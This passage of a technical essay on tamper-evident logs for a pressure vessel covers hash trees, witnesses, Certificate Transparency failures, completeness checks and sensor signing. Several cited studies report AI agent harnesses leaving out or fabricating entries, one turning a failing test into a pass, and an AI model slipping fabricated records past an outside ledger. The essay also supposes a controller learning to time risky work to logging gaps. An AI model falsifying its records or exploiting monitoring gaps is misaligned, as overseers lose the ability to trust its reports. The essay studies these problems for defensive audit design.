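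Ma and Tsudik's scheme folds each new signature into a single combined one and erases the individual signatures. Nobody can remove a signature from the combined one without knowing that signature, so if someone deletes entries from the end of the log, the combined signature no longer verifies. However, checking one entry requires checking all of them.

### A tree over eight readings

A hash held by someone else can expose tampering by both operators and intruders, but checking an entry against it is slow if the log is a plain hash chain. To show that the first reading of January is covered by the hash the certifier recorded at the end of that December, someone has to process the whole year's entries. A Merkle tree reduces this to a few dozen steps.

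Take eight readings, r₁ to r₈, and hash each one to get a₁ to a₈. Then hash these in pairs, and hash the results in pairs, until one hash is left:

- a₁₂ = H(a₁, a₂), and likewise a₃₄, a₅₆ and a₇₈
- a₁₋₄ = H(a₁₂, a₃₄) and a₅₋₈ = H(a₅₆, a₇₈)
- T₈ = H(a₁₋₄, a₅₋₈)

The top hash T₈ fixes all eight readings. If the certifier holds T₈ and asks about the third reading, the operator sends the reading and three hashes: a₄, a₁₂ and a₅₋₈. The certifier hashes the reading to get a₃, combines a₃ with a₄ to get a₃₄, combines a₁₂ with a₃₄ to get a₁₋₄, and combines a₁₋₄ with a₅₋₈. If the result is T₈, the third reading was 9.2 bar when the logger computed T₈. The three hashes form an inclusion proof. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a year of readings needs at most 25 hashes, or 800 bytes with SHA-256.

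The certifier must also check that the operator has only added readings to the log. Suppose the certifier noted the top hash when the log had six readings, T₆ = H(a₁₋₄, a₅₆), and the operator now presents T₈. The operator sends a₁₋₄, a₅₆ and a₇₈. The certifier computes T₆ from the first two hashes and T₈ from all three. If both match the hashes the certifier already has, the first six readings are the same in both logs.

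This consistency proof works because the same a₁₋₄ has to produce both top hashes. If the operator changed the third reading between the two, T₆ needs the old value of a₁₋₄ and T₈ needs the new one. The proof contains no readings, so an outside party can check the log's growth without learning anything about the plant. The method is the same for uneven sizes, but the proofs are a little longer. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* works through the step from 7 entries to 13, which takes six hashes, and gives an upper limit of about three times the number of levels. For the vessel's year, that is at most 75 hashes, or 2,400 bytes.

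### Crosby and Wallach's untrusted logger

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a tree of this kind for a situation much like the vessel's. They don't trust the logger at all, and they trust the clients that send it events only while those events are being added. They also assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. After each event the logger returns a signed top hash, which the client must pass to the auditors immediately. Otherwise the client could later help the logger undo the entry.

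They also insist that someone audit the log. If the logger knows that nobody will ever audit a certain top hash, it can tamper with everything that hash covers without being caught. Auditors can check a random sample, as long as every top hash has some chance of being in it. A certifier who collects the vessel's checkpoints but never asks for a proof gains very little.

Their prototype ran on an ordinary desktop processor of the time. They fed it 80 million events, made by replaying 106 hours of server logs twenty times.

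| Measurement | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Events added per second, each with a signature | 1,750 |
| Events added per second, with signing done elsewhere | 10,500 |
| Storage for the events, and for the tree | 14.0 GB and 13.6 GB |
| Size of an inclusion proof for a random event | about 3 KB |
| The same proof from a plain hash chain | about 800 MB |
| Inclusion proofs per second, recent events in memory | 8,600 |
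| Inclusion proofs per second, events anywhere on disk | 32 |

A hash tree is fast enough for the vessel's log, which gains one reading per second. The prototype used SHA-1, and a builder today would need longer hashes, but the tree would still be fast enough.

Crosby and Wallach also show how to search such a log without trusting the operator's answer. Each node of the tree can store the highest pressure beneath it, and the hashes cover these maximums too. Suppose the left half of the eight readings has a maximum of 9.2 bar and the right half 8.8. If the certifier asks for every reading above 9.1 bar, the operator opens the left half down to the third reading and leaves the right half closed. The certifier can see from the right half's maximum that nothing in it qualifies.

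For a year with ten high readings, the answer requires a few hundred hashes instead of all 31 million readings. This works only if the maximums are correct, so auditors must check them too. The same method lets an operator delete old, unremarkable readings and prove that none of the deleted readings were above the threshold.

### Different histories for different readers

All of these checks compare a log with what one reader saw earlier, so they miss a split view, in which an operator keeps two logs and shows them to different readers. The operator shows the insurer, who already knows about the surge, a log with a reading of 9.2 bar at 14:03:09. The certifier sees only the other log, where the reading is 8.9 bar. Both logs are valid, and entries are only ever added to them. *Agent Flight Recorder* tested split views at ten positions, and neither the chain nor the tree detected any of them.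 When the system also compared each top hash with a copy stored outside the system, it detected all ten.

*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* explains why a split view is risky for the operator. The certifier will accept only extensions of the false log, so the operator has to keep extending it forever and never mix up the two readers. If the certifier and the insurer ever compare checkpoints, they will find two different top hashes for the same log size. The operator signed both, so it can't blame the insurer. But the certifier and the insurer may never compare checkpoints, and a certificate shouldn't depend on whether they happen to. The builder can choose among several outside parties to hold the hashes, and each choice means trusting someone different.

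A timestamp authority signs a statement that a certain hash existed at a certain time. The certifier has to trust the authority to keep an accurate clock, protect its key, and refuse to backdate statements for paying customers. The authority also doesn't protect against a split view, since it will stamp the top hashes of both logs.

In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) wanted to remove the need to trust the time-stamping service. Their procedures make backdating infeasible even if the service helps. *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) describes the basic scheme, in which users send in requests and the service publishes one hash at regular intervals in a widely available place. Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and its *Our Technology* describes a weekly summary hash printed in *The New York Times*.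 Libraries around the world archive the newspaper, so anyone can check an old record without Surety's help. Every reader also sees the same printed hash, which rules out a split view for anything it covers.

Witnesses offer similar protection at shorter intervals. A witness keeps the last checkpoint it received and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. It stores only about 40 bytes per log and never receives any readings. The certifier has to trust the witness not to sign two conflicting histories or lose its stored checkpoint.

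Using several witnesses reduces the trust required in any one of them. Suppose a checkpoint counts only if three of four witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting histories would then need six signatures, and since honest witnesses sign only one history each, the operator would need at least two dishonest ones. The log can still continue if one witness is offline. For the vessel, the witnesses could be the regulator, the insurer, a neighbouring plant and the certifier.

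Schneier and Kelsey describe a looser version in which each machine records other machines' latest hashes in its own log. The operator would then have to rewrite the neighbour's log as well to rewrite the vessel's.

A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep jointly. The certifier can use it without trusting any particular organisation, but must still trust that no group controls enough of the network to rewrite the ledger and that the network will last as long as the vessel. An operator could also keep two logs and post each one's top hash in a different place, so all readers must agree in advance where to look.

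Brömme, who proposes blockchains for recording the actions of AI agents, explains that a posted hash shows only that the data existed by the time the network confirmed the entry, not when someone created the data or whether it is true. Entries may also appear in a different order from the events, because fees and network delays affect which one the network confirms first. Brömme accepts timestamp authorities and public logs as alternatives if their assumptions are stated. With a log that the operator controls, however, one must still trust the operator.

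| Who holds the hash | What the certifier has to trust | Does it stop a split view? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timestamp authority | It never signs a false time | No |
| Newspaper | Every reader gets the same edition | Yes |
| Three of four witnesses | At most one of them is dishonest | Yes |
| Public blockchain | Nobody can rewrite the network's history | Only if all readers look in the same place |

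Witnesses seem the best choice for the vessel. They cost little, they can sign every minute, and the parties with an interest in its safety are few and easy to name.

### How often to take a checkpoint

The operator can rewrite any entry made since the last checkpoint held by an outside party. At one reading per second, that is up to 60 readings with a checkpoint every minute, 3,600 with hourly checkpoints, and 604,800 with a weekly hash in a newspaper. If checkpoints come on the hour, the operator has almost 57 minutes to alter the entry from 14:03:09, but only a second to alter the one from 14:59:59.

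A checkpoint with a size, a hash and a signature takes about 100 bytes, so a year of checkpoints at one per minute takes about 53 MB. The interval should be shorter than the time a person needs to notice a bad reading, decide to hide it and edit the log. One minute seems short enough. A program that edits readings automatically can act within a second, so no practical interval will stop it. Guarding against such a program requires the sensor itself to sign each reading before the operator's computer can change it.

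Outages matter more than the planned interval. If the connection to the witnesses fails for 40 minutes, 2,400 readings are unprotected, and the operator can cause such a failure by unplugging a cable. The certificate should therefore specify how to treat readings taken during an outage. For example, it could exclude any reading that no witnessed checkpoint covered within five minutes.

Witnessed checkpoints also help settle disputes about dates. If the certifier approved the vessel in March and later claims that the bad readings arrived afterward, an inclusion proof against a February checkpoint shows that the readings were already in the log. An operator who invents a warning after an accident can't produce an inclusion proof for it against any checkpoint from before the accident.

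### Certificate Transparency

The largest public system of this kind, Certificate Transparency, logs website certificates, the signed statements that tell a browser which key belongs to which site. A careless or dishonest certification authority can issue a certificate to the wrong person, so the logs are public and site owners can look for certificates they never requested. Ayer, who runs a monitoring service for these logs, writes in *How CT Logs Fail* that browsers have stopped trusting several untrustworthy authorities as a result. According to *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again*, Ayer's company keeps a copy of every log's contents in a 51-terabyte database, far more than the records for a pressure vessel would need.

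In the original design, the log returned a signed promise to add a website's certificate soon, because a site in an emergency couldn't wait up to a day for the log to add it, as Educated Guesswork explains. Readers asked the log's server for proofs, and the server usually generated them from a database.

The current design, called static, stores the tree in files called tiles. Readers download the tiles and compute the proofs themselves. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* calculates that in a log of 100 million entries, a typical proof takes three 8 KB tiles and a small part of a fourth. Finished tiles never change, so anyone can copy and serve them. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* puts the cost of running the first such log at about $10,000 a year.

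Static logs have spread quickly. Google's browser Chrome began to accept them in March 2025 and requires them to add entries within a minute (DeBlasio, *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, 2025). At first, each website certificate also needed a promise from at least one log of the old kind. DeBlasio proposed dropping that rule in November 2025 (*Discussion*, 2025), by which time three operators had static logs that Chrome accepted. Let's Encrypt, a large certification authority, set 28 February 2026 as the date for shutting down its old logs (Aas, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, 2025).

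These logs have also failed fairly often. Ayer (2025), in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 failures since 2016, of which 16 were fatal, meaning the log had to be retired.

| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The log never added an entry it had promised to add | 6 | 6 |
| The log added entries too late | 5 | 0 |
| The log was down for several days | 5 | 3 |
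| The log signed top hashes that contradict each other | 4 | 4 |
| Lost data, an inconsistent entry, a compromised key | 1 each | 3 |

Ayer traces only one of these failures to a security compromise. Ayer lists the causes of four as unknown, though they were probably due to the delay between promising an entry and adding it. The others had causes such as unsuitable databases, configuration mistakes and, in two cases, cosmic rays. In 2017, an outage at Amazon's storage service triggered an automatic restoration of data at the company Venafi. Topletz (2017) reported in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* that Venafi's log then signed contradictory top hashes, although no website certificates were lost.

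A vessel's operator could easily restore the log from an hour-old backup and carry on. This would drop up to 3,600 readings, and the next consistency proof would fail just as it would after fraud. The certifier can't tell the two cases apart from the hashes and should treat them alike. The certificate should no longer depend on any reading after the last good checkpoint unless the operator can prove that reading.

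A single flipped bit can ruin a log just as permanently. If it changes a stored hash before the log signs the top hash, no real entry will match the stored hash, and nobody can construct one that does. Website certificates usually carry promises from several logs, so the web can tolerate the loss of one. The vessel's builder can get similar protection by sending each reading to two logs on separate machines.

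Copies also help with repairs. *Oak 2022*, an incident report on one of Let's Encrypt's logs, describes a database migration that left some entries with wrong times. Google's mirror of the log still had the original time of an affected entry to the millisecond.

Ayer recommends three changes that would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. A log should issue no promises until it has signed and stored the new top hash. It should keep its data in fixed files instead of a database. Its software should also detect configuration mistakes, such as a test log that uses the real log's key, which happened in 2016. The vessel's logger should follow the same rules and confirm a reading only after it has stored the new top hash.

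When a log stops accepting entries, Google publishes its final size, as Google Chrome's *Log States* explains, and monitors keep checking whether it grows. Similarly, when the vessel goes out of service, the certifier can publish the final size and top hash of its log, so that a reassuring entry added years later would be detected.

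## Checking that nothing was left out of the log

Hash trees and witnesses protect a reading only after the logger has written it. Suppose P1 measures 10.6 bar at 14:03:09 and the logging software discards the reading before it computes a hash. The next entry links to the one from 14:03:08, and every witness signs the next checkpoint because the new log extends the old one. The log therefore passes these integrity checks even though it is incomplete.

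An ordinary crash can also remove entries from a log without breaking its hash chain. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) studied a service that decides whether an AI agent may use a tool and stores each decision in a hash chain. In a deliberately weakened version, the database confirmed each entry before saving it to disk. Shaw crashed this database in five runs and lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run. Every chain still passed verification, and an outside checkpoint would have exposed the loss only if it already covered the missing entries.

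### Occurrence and completeness

Financial auditors have long distinguished occurrence, meaning that recorded transactions took place, from completeness, meaning that the accounts include every transaction they should. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on evidence for audits of listed companies, makes this distinction.

An auditor tests occurrence by picking an entry in the accounts and looking for the delivery it describes, and tests completeness by working the other way, from a delivery in the carrier's papers to the entry. A certifier who starts from the vessel's log can confirm every entry in it without noticing that one is missing. To test completeness, the certifier has to start from evidence outside the log, such as a maintenance report that the relief valve had opened.

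The PCAOB standard adds that more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality. For example, 31 million readings collected over a year through one logger don't help a certifier decide whether that logger drops readings.

### Two histories with the same log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that a log of this kind can't support a claim about every action. The paper's example is an agent that sends emails, but the argument also works for the vessel. The controller can open a vent to release gas. Suppose the plant requires a supervisor to approve each opening in advance, and the operator claims that every opening in March had approval.

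Their model has four parts:

- The audited party, here the operator and its controller, writes its own records. It may leave out an action, but it never records one it did not take.
- An independent writer, outside the audited party's control, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party can't change or forge these records.
- A world is one possible history of March, including the records, that fits these rules.
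- A decision rule reads some of the records and answers "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The rule is sound if it answers "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

In one case, the controller opens the vent twice, with approval both times, and the log contains both openings. In a second case, it also opens the vent a third time without approval, and the operator leaves that opening out of the log. The two logs are identical, including their hashes, so a rule that reads only the log must return the same result in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule must return "undecidable", a result called the same-records lemma.

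A corollary extends the result to other records. Suppose that in every world an unapproved opening could be added without changing the independent records the rule uses. Then a sound rule never returns "supported". If the claim is false, that answer is wrong. If the claim is true, a second world has the same records but one more opening, which is unapproved and unlogged, so the lemma applies.

Another corollary shows that signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the operator's entries don't help detect omissions. An opening that was never logged changes no signature or top hash. The vessel's four witnesses are independent of the operator, but they sign only what the operator submitted.

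A claim about every action is much easier to refute than to support. If an independent flow meter shows that the controller opened the vent, and a complete list of approvals has none for that opening, then the claim that every opening was approved is false, whatever else is missing. The list has to be complete because the violation is a missing approval. Showing that the pressure exceeded its limit doesn't require a complete record. One authentic reading of 10.6 bar, from a sensor with an error of at most 0.5 bar, means the gas was at 10.1 bar or more, even if the operator has lost the rest of the year's log.

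### An outside ledger for AI agents

The proof shows that an independent record is necessary, but not how well one works in practice. *HEARSAY* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI agents that write software. The record of an agent's run comes from its harness, the program that passes messages between the AI model and its tools. The study examined sixteen harnesses and found none whose record an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

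Researchers gave one harness, aider, a hash chain over its own record and then made it write false records while it ran. In 14 runs, it left out one of the model's replies. In another 14, it added a statement the model never made, that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

Meanwhile, a separate process outside the harness kept a ledger at two points that no harness can avoid. It logged every message to and from the model, and every program started and file changed on the computer. Dai and colleagues then compared the ledger with the record. Ledger entries missing from the record were omissions, and record entries with no match in the ledger had been fabricated or changed. Dai and colleagues caught all 28 falsehoods this way.

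This was an easy test, because they knew in advance what was false. For a harder one, they fixed the comparison rules before collecting 84 new records from three harnesses, then made 66 copies with one alteration each. The comparison found 64 of the 66 alterations. The search for fabrications raised no alarms on the 84 originals. The search for omissions did, correctly, because the SWE-agent harness had left tool calls out of its record in 19 of 28 runs. The search flagged 15 of those 19.

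The comparison raised no false alarms only after the researchers tuned it. On an earlier set of 115 unaltered records, it flagged 37 with the exemptions they had chosen beforehand, and 1 after they added more. Careful reading is still a poor substitute for the comparison. The best AI model they asked to spot alterations from the record alone caught 49 percent of them and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the unaltered records.

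Three of the further tests bear on the vessel:

- In some runs the harness turned a failing test result into a pass before either the model or the record received it. The ledger of messages then contained the same lie. Only the other half of the ledger, which logged how each program had ended, exposed it, in all 11 runs where there was a failing result to change. Similarly, an outside copy of P1's signal would repeat any error P1 makes.
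- An AI model that knew the rules got 35 fabrications past the comparison by reusing genuine sentences. After a one-line repair, which let each ledger entry vouch for only one entry in the record, all 50 new attempts failed. The vessel's certifier should match entries one to one as well, because a genuine reading of 8.7 bar is easy to reuse.
- The design assumes that whoever runs the ledger is honest. As a check, they obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls, and every copy matched. At the vessel the operator is a suspect, so somebody else has to keep the ledger.

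The experiments covered five harnesses and fourteen programming tasks of at most seven minutes each. They are good evidence that a second account exposes omissions that a hash chain can't, but the detection rates probably won't be the same in a chemical plant.

### When the second writer is wrong

The experiment with aider shows that an audited party can invent log entries as well as omit them. Allowing for invented entries in Zhao's model only adds possible histories, so an undecidable claim stays undecidable. But it does make claims harder to refute. An employee with a grudge might have invented a damaging entry in the operator's own log, so the independent record would have to show the violation.

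The premise that the second writer is accurate is more doubtful. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, describe an attempt by China's central government to create such a writer. City governments wanted low pollution readings, and a common way to get them was to spray water near the sensors. In 2016 the central government handed the monitoring stations to six private firms and paid them itself.

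Cities then started giving other work to the firm that ran their own stations. The probability of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. After a contract, the pollution that the stations reported fell, while satellite measurements showed no change. The satellites were less precise than the stations, but they were the better check because the cities couldn't influence them. Fisman and colleagues estimate that the collusion undid 65 to 130 percent of the reform's improvement in the cities involved. A firm that reads the vessel's relief-valve counter should therefore not sell maintenance to the plant.

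Events can also bypass an accurate second writer. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording groups of AI agents, puts witnesses at points such as tool calls and messages between agents. Each witness numbers the entries on each channel, so an omission leaves a visible gap, but only on channels that pass a witness. Even rare bypasses can make an estimate of the total number of actions unreliable. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) simulated a gateway that numbered agents' actions while 5 percent of them went around it. A 95 percent confidence interval based on gaps in the numbering contained the true total in only 0.2 percent of trials. A hand-valved pipe that bypassed the vessel's flow meter would create the same problem.

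If the two records disagree, the certifier still has to find out why. In one of Zhao and colleagues' illustrations, a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log shows three. The log may have dropped one, the agent may have sent one outside its logged path, or a person may have used the account. Likewise, if the relief-valve counter advances by four but the log shows three surges, a technician may have tested the valve. The counter should therefore come with a signed list of tests.

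### Readings that arrive on schedule

Pressure readings are easier to check for completeness than emails, because the certifier knows how many to expect. At one reading per second, the log should contain 86,400 readings for each day.

Sequence numbers help show whether a gap in the log means that readings were lost or never taken. P1 should number each reading before the operator's computer receives it, because a logger that assigns the numbers can discard a reading first and leave no gap in the numbering. Suppose the log contains reading 51,000 at 14:09:59, and the next entry is from 14:14:00. If that entry is number 51,241, P1 took 240 readings that never reached the log. If it is number 51,001, P1 took no readings for four minutes. The counter must keep its value when the power fails, or a restart could hide which of these happened.

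When P1 can't measure, for example during calibration, it should send a signed entry such as "14:10:00, P1, no data, calibration", so that a reader of the log can tell a sensor outage from a deletion. The entry gives no information about the pressure, so the certificate should still treat those seconds as missing. Otherwise an operator could hide an afternoon of bad readings by starting a calibration.

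Shaw's main design makes action depend on the record. The service saves each decision before answering, and refuses to answer if the save fails. Across 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault and 155,946 requests, no decision that a client received was missing from the chain. Some clients can be set to proceed without an answer, but they must first save a marker that the action ran without a decision.

For the vessel, the equivalent is a fallback that turns off the heater and the feed when a reading fails to arrive. After a reading of 9.0 bar, the gas may be at 9.5 bar, and at 0.4 bar per second it reaches 10 bar after 1.25 seconds. The next reading is due after 1 second, so the fallback has only 0.25 seconds to act, even if the pressure stops rising as soon as the heater and feed are off. If the engineers lower the limit on recorded pressure to 8.6 bar, the fallback has 1.25 seconds. It interrupts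 operation every time a reading is lost.

Shaw also found 287 decisions in the chain that never reached a client and 4,548 that arrived too late. The chain listed decisions, not actions. Similarly, an entry in the vessel's log recording the controller's order to close the feed valve doesn't show that the valve closed.

### A day with 270 readings missing

Suppose the vessel has no such fallback yet, and its log for one day has 86,130 of the 86,400 readings, or 99.7 percent. Of the 270 missing readings, 30 are isolated and 240 form the gap from 14:10:00 to 14:13:59. The last reading before that gap is 8.6 bar and the first one after it is 8.7 bar.

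With a sensor error of 0.5 bar, the gas may have been at 9.1 bar when the gap began. It could pass 10 bar in just over two seconds. Within four minutes it could reach 10.4 bar, open the relief valve and return to 8.7 bar, and the 86,130 remaining readings would look the same as on a normal day.

The certificate can exclude the gaps and cover only 86,130 seconds of the day. This is honest if the certificate states the exclusion, but the gaps may not be random. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined an air-pollution monitor in Jersey City that was suspected of being deliberately shut down. It took 33 percent fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. They then tested more than 1,300 US monitors and found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas.

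Scheduled gaps can be just as misleading. Some US air pollution monitors measure only every sixth day, and *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to show that pollution is significantly worse on the days between. If the vessel's logger restarts every Sunday at 03:00, an operator could save the riskiest work for that minute, and a controller trained to avoid high readings might learn to do the same.

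The certifier can also use the world model to bound how high the pressure could have risen in each gap. An isolated missing reading leaves two seconds between entries, and pressure can rise by 0.8 bar in that time. If the reading before the gap was m, the gas stayed at or below m + 0.5 + 0.8, which is within 10 bar if m was at most 8.7. Suppose that holds for 26 of the 30 isolated gaps, and the other four followed readings of 8.8 or 8.9 bar. In those four, the gas could have reached as much as 10.2 bar. The method is useless for the long gap, because the model allows a rise of 96.4 bar in 241 seconds.

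The strictest way to treat gaps in a log is to count every missing second as a violation until other evidence shows that none occurred. US rules for sulphur dioxide monitors use a graded version of this approach. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, an operator whose monitor delivered data between 80 and 90 percent of the time must fill each missing hour with the highest value from the previous 720 hours of valid operation. If availability was somewhat better, the operator can sometimes use the 95th percentile of those values instead. If no earlier valid data exist, another eCFR rule requires the highest value that could occur.

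Those rules sensibly penalize missing data, but most of the substitute values wouldn't work for the vessel. Its controller keeps recorded pressure at or below 9 bar, so filling the gap with the highest earlier reading would always make the vessel appear safe. Only the highest possible value is suitable for a limit that the gas pressure must never exceed.

For this day, it seems best to use the world model to clear 26 seconds and have the certificate count the other 244 as violations unless a second record shows that the gas stayed below 10 bar.

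### Choosing a second record

The most useful second record here keeps a trace of an event after it is over. Some pressure gauges have an extra pointer that the main one pushes upward and leaves at the highest value so far. If an inspector reset that pointer in the morning and it stands at 9.6 bar in the evening, with an error of at most 0.2 bar, the gas never passed 9.8 bar in between, including at the times of the 270 missing readings.

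| Second record | What it can show | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gauge with a maximum pointer | The highest pressure since the last reset | The time of the peak, and a secret reset |
| Counter on the relief valve | Each time the valve opened | A peak between 10 and 10.4 bar |
| Gas supplier's meter | Gas fed to the vessel at times missing from the log | Pressure that rose from heating alone |
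| Receipt signed by the valve | A command that the log leaves out | A valve that someone turned by hand |

Like the mail gateway, the supplier's meter is outside the operator's control, and all the feed gas has to pass through it. For a command, the device or service that receives it can sign a receipt. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes this for AI agents. Each service that an agent calls signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log with outside witnesses. Neither the agent nor the company running it can forge a receipt without a service's key. Each receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds to compute.

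A receipt shows that a call happened, but an agent can act without leaving one if it doesn't call a participating service, and a service may collude with the operator. The log can also return ten receipts when it has twenty, and all ten will verify. Figuera suggests downloading the whole log, using several logs, or having the log sign a statement that its answer is complete. Services also have little reason to issue receipts, and none did when Figuera wrote. A plant can solve this by requiring that the valves it buys issue receipts, provided the manufacturer, not the operator, controls the keys.

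Two incomplete records can also be used to estimate how many events both missed. Suppose the operator's log has 40 vent openings for the year, a neighbour's gas detector has 30, and 24 appear in both. The log contains 24 of the detector's 30 openings, or 80 percent, so the true total is about 40 / 0.8 = 50. The two records contain 46 different openings between them, which leaves about four in neither. The calculation assumes that an opening missing from one record is no more likely to be missing from the other.

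Theodoro tested a more elaborate version on replayed agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the programs that forwarded the logs. The 95 percent interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded 23 other runs because of faults. If those count as failures, the result no longer clearly meets the 90 percent target. Without a record of the final state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

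The method also fails without warning. In a simulation, Theodoro raised the loss rate by a fifth for actions that leave no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number in 18.7 percent of trials but was barely wider than before. Someone who hides vent openings will choose which ones to hide, so the estimate can help detect careless logging but shouldn't be used as evidence that nothing was concealed.

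A second record also helps little if the same event stops both. Fortune (2025) reported that both flight recorders on the Jeju Air jet that crashed in South Korea in December 2024 stopped recording four minutes before the crash. The leading theory soon afterwards was a complete loss of electrical power. AVweb's *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash* reported that a third source, the aircraft's position broadcast, had stopped at the same moment.

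The vessel's builder should look for anything the log and the second record share: a power supply, a network switch, a clock, a maintenance contractor, a pipe to the gas, or a connection that the controller can reach. A second gauge on the same short pipe as P1 would measure the same trapped gas whenever the controller closed the cleaning valve, so the second gauge needs its own opening into the vessel. A mechanical pointer or counter needs no electricity and has no network port. Before the plant starts up, the certifier can switch off the power supply, the network switch and the logging computer one at a time and note which records stop.

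## Signing readings at the sensor

A program on the operator's computer can change a reading from 9.2 to 8.9 bar before any hash or witness covers it. If P1 signs the reading first, the program can still change the value, but the signature will no longer match. The controller should check signatures as well as the certifier. It would then have rejected the entries from the database script that rewrote every value above 8.9 bar, instead of continuing to heat.

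A valid signature establishes that someone used a particular private key on exactly this message. To conclude that P1 measured 9.2 bar at 14:03:09, the certifier needs four further conditions:

- The matching public key belongs to the sensor on this vessel.
- Nobody outside P1 can use the private key.
- Nobody can forge signatures of this type without the key.
- The chip that holds the key signs only values from P1's own transducer.

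### What the message has to contain

If P1 signed only the number 8.7, anyone could attach that number to a different time or vessel, so the signed message needs six fields.

| Field | What someone could do without it |
| --- | --- |
| Value | Replace 10.4 bar with 8.7 bar |
| Unit | Present 9.4 bar above atmospheric pressure as 9.4 bar in total, when the total is about 10.4 |
| Sensor identity | Pass off the neighbouring vessel's reading as P1's, if one chip signs for both |
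| Counter | Send yesterday's 8.7 bar again, or drop a reading without leaving a gap |
| Time | Deliver genuine readings in the right order but ten minutes late |
| Calibration version | Load last year's correction table, which makes P1 read 0.7 bar low, and claim to be using this year's |

A counter alone can't reveal a delay, so each reading also needs a time. The counter is still necessary because, if someone sets P1's clock back an hour, P1 signs a second reading for each second of that hour and the operator can keep whichever is lower. The counter gives the two readings different numbers, so discarding one leaves a gap in the sequence.

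The format also has to fix where each field ends. If P1 joined the counter directly to the value, reading number 5,100 at 10.4 bar would become "510010.4". Reading number 51,001 at 0.4 bar would produce the same string, so the same signature would be valid for both.

### The host and the monitor

Signing sensor data goes back to Cold War plans for verifying limits on nuclear tests. A monitoring country would place seismic stations in a host country to detect underground explosions. The host would control the ground around each station and the cable out of it, so it could replace the readings from an explosion with quiet ones. The host would also have reason to distrust the monitor, which could use the station to send out other information or could falsely report an explosion.

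Encrypting the readings would protect the monitor, but the host couldn't see what was leaving its territory. It is better to send the readings unencrypted, each with a tag that depends on a secret key, so that the host can read them but not forge them. However, the monitor has the same key as the sensor and could forge a tag itself, so a third country couldn't tell whether the host or the monitor was lying.

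In 1988, Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, described a solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. His scheme combines two or more authentication channels, and each party has to trust only the part it supplied. In the simplest version, the host and the monitor each supply a unit with its own key, and a reading counts only if both units have authenticated it. An undetectable forgery then requires all the parties to collude. If one party publishes its own key to discredit the record, the others can still trust the record because each relies on its own unit. The parties can also convince an outside arbiter that the data are authentic.

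On the vessel, the operator and the certifier would each supply a signing chip for P1. This also protects the operator, because a certifier that wanted to change the dates on bad readings so that they fall after its approval would need the operator's chip to sign them again.

Simmons starts by assuming that the system for acquiring the data is sound, so the parties can cheat only by forging, changing or resending messages. The vessel's builder can't assume this. Suppose the converter that turns P1's electrical signal into numbers feeds the operator's chip, which passes each number on to the certifier's chip. The operator's chip could subtract 1.7 bar from each reading before signing it and passing it on, and both signatures would be valid. Each chip therefore has to receive the converter's output directly, and both parties have to inspect the wiring.

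Sandia built several generations of such devices. *Seismic Data Authenticator* (1997), a post to the Cypherpunks mailing list, mentions a 1992 Sandia report on the third generation.

### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 meant that many countries, rather than two, needed to authenticate monitoring data. If they all shared a secret key to check the data, any of them could forge it. Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) therefore recommended public-key signatures at every critical station for such treaties. Herrington reports in *Data surety demonstrations* that Sandia then demonstrated signing hardware in both a retrofitted system and a new one.

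The treaty's planned network has 321 monitoring stations. Coxhead and Jepsen (2009), in *Putting the CTBT into practice*, explain that the organisation running it collects and screens data but does not judge whether a country has broken the treaty. Each member state makes that judgment itself, so each needs to be able to check the signatures. They add that several stations, usually in different countries, would detect most events of interest. If a host country falsified one station's data, those data would therefore conflict with data from stations it doesn't control.

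Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes the protection of a single station:

- The equipment stands in a locked vault, cabinet or building with a switch that detects entry. Stations that send continuous waveforms report the switch's state in the data itself.
- A security token generates the private key internally. The station attaches a signature to each frame, a short block of data.
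- The international data centre and the national centres check the signatures. The international centre does not use data with failed signatures to detect events.
- Remote commands, such as an order to calibrate, also need signatures, which the station has to check.

Discarding data with failed signatures is sensible in a network with overlapping stations, but risky for a single vessel. An operator could hide a reading of 10.6 bar by flipping just one bit of its signature. Under the certificate, a reading with a failed signature should count as missing.

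These methods are in current use. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* describes a course that the treaty organisation scheduled in April 2026 for the people who manage the stations' keys. They were to learn to generate key pairs and install certificates, the signed statements that link a public key to a station. Some certificates go into station software, and others into particular models of digitizer, the network's name for a converter.

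### Where to sign

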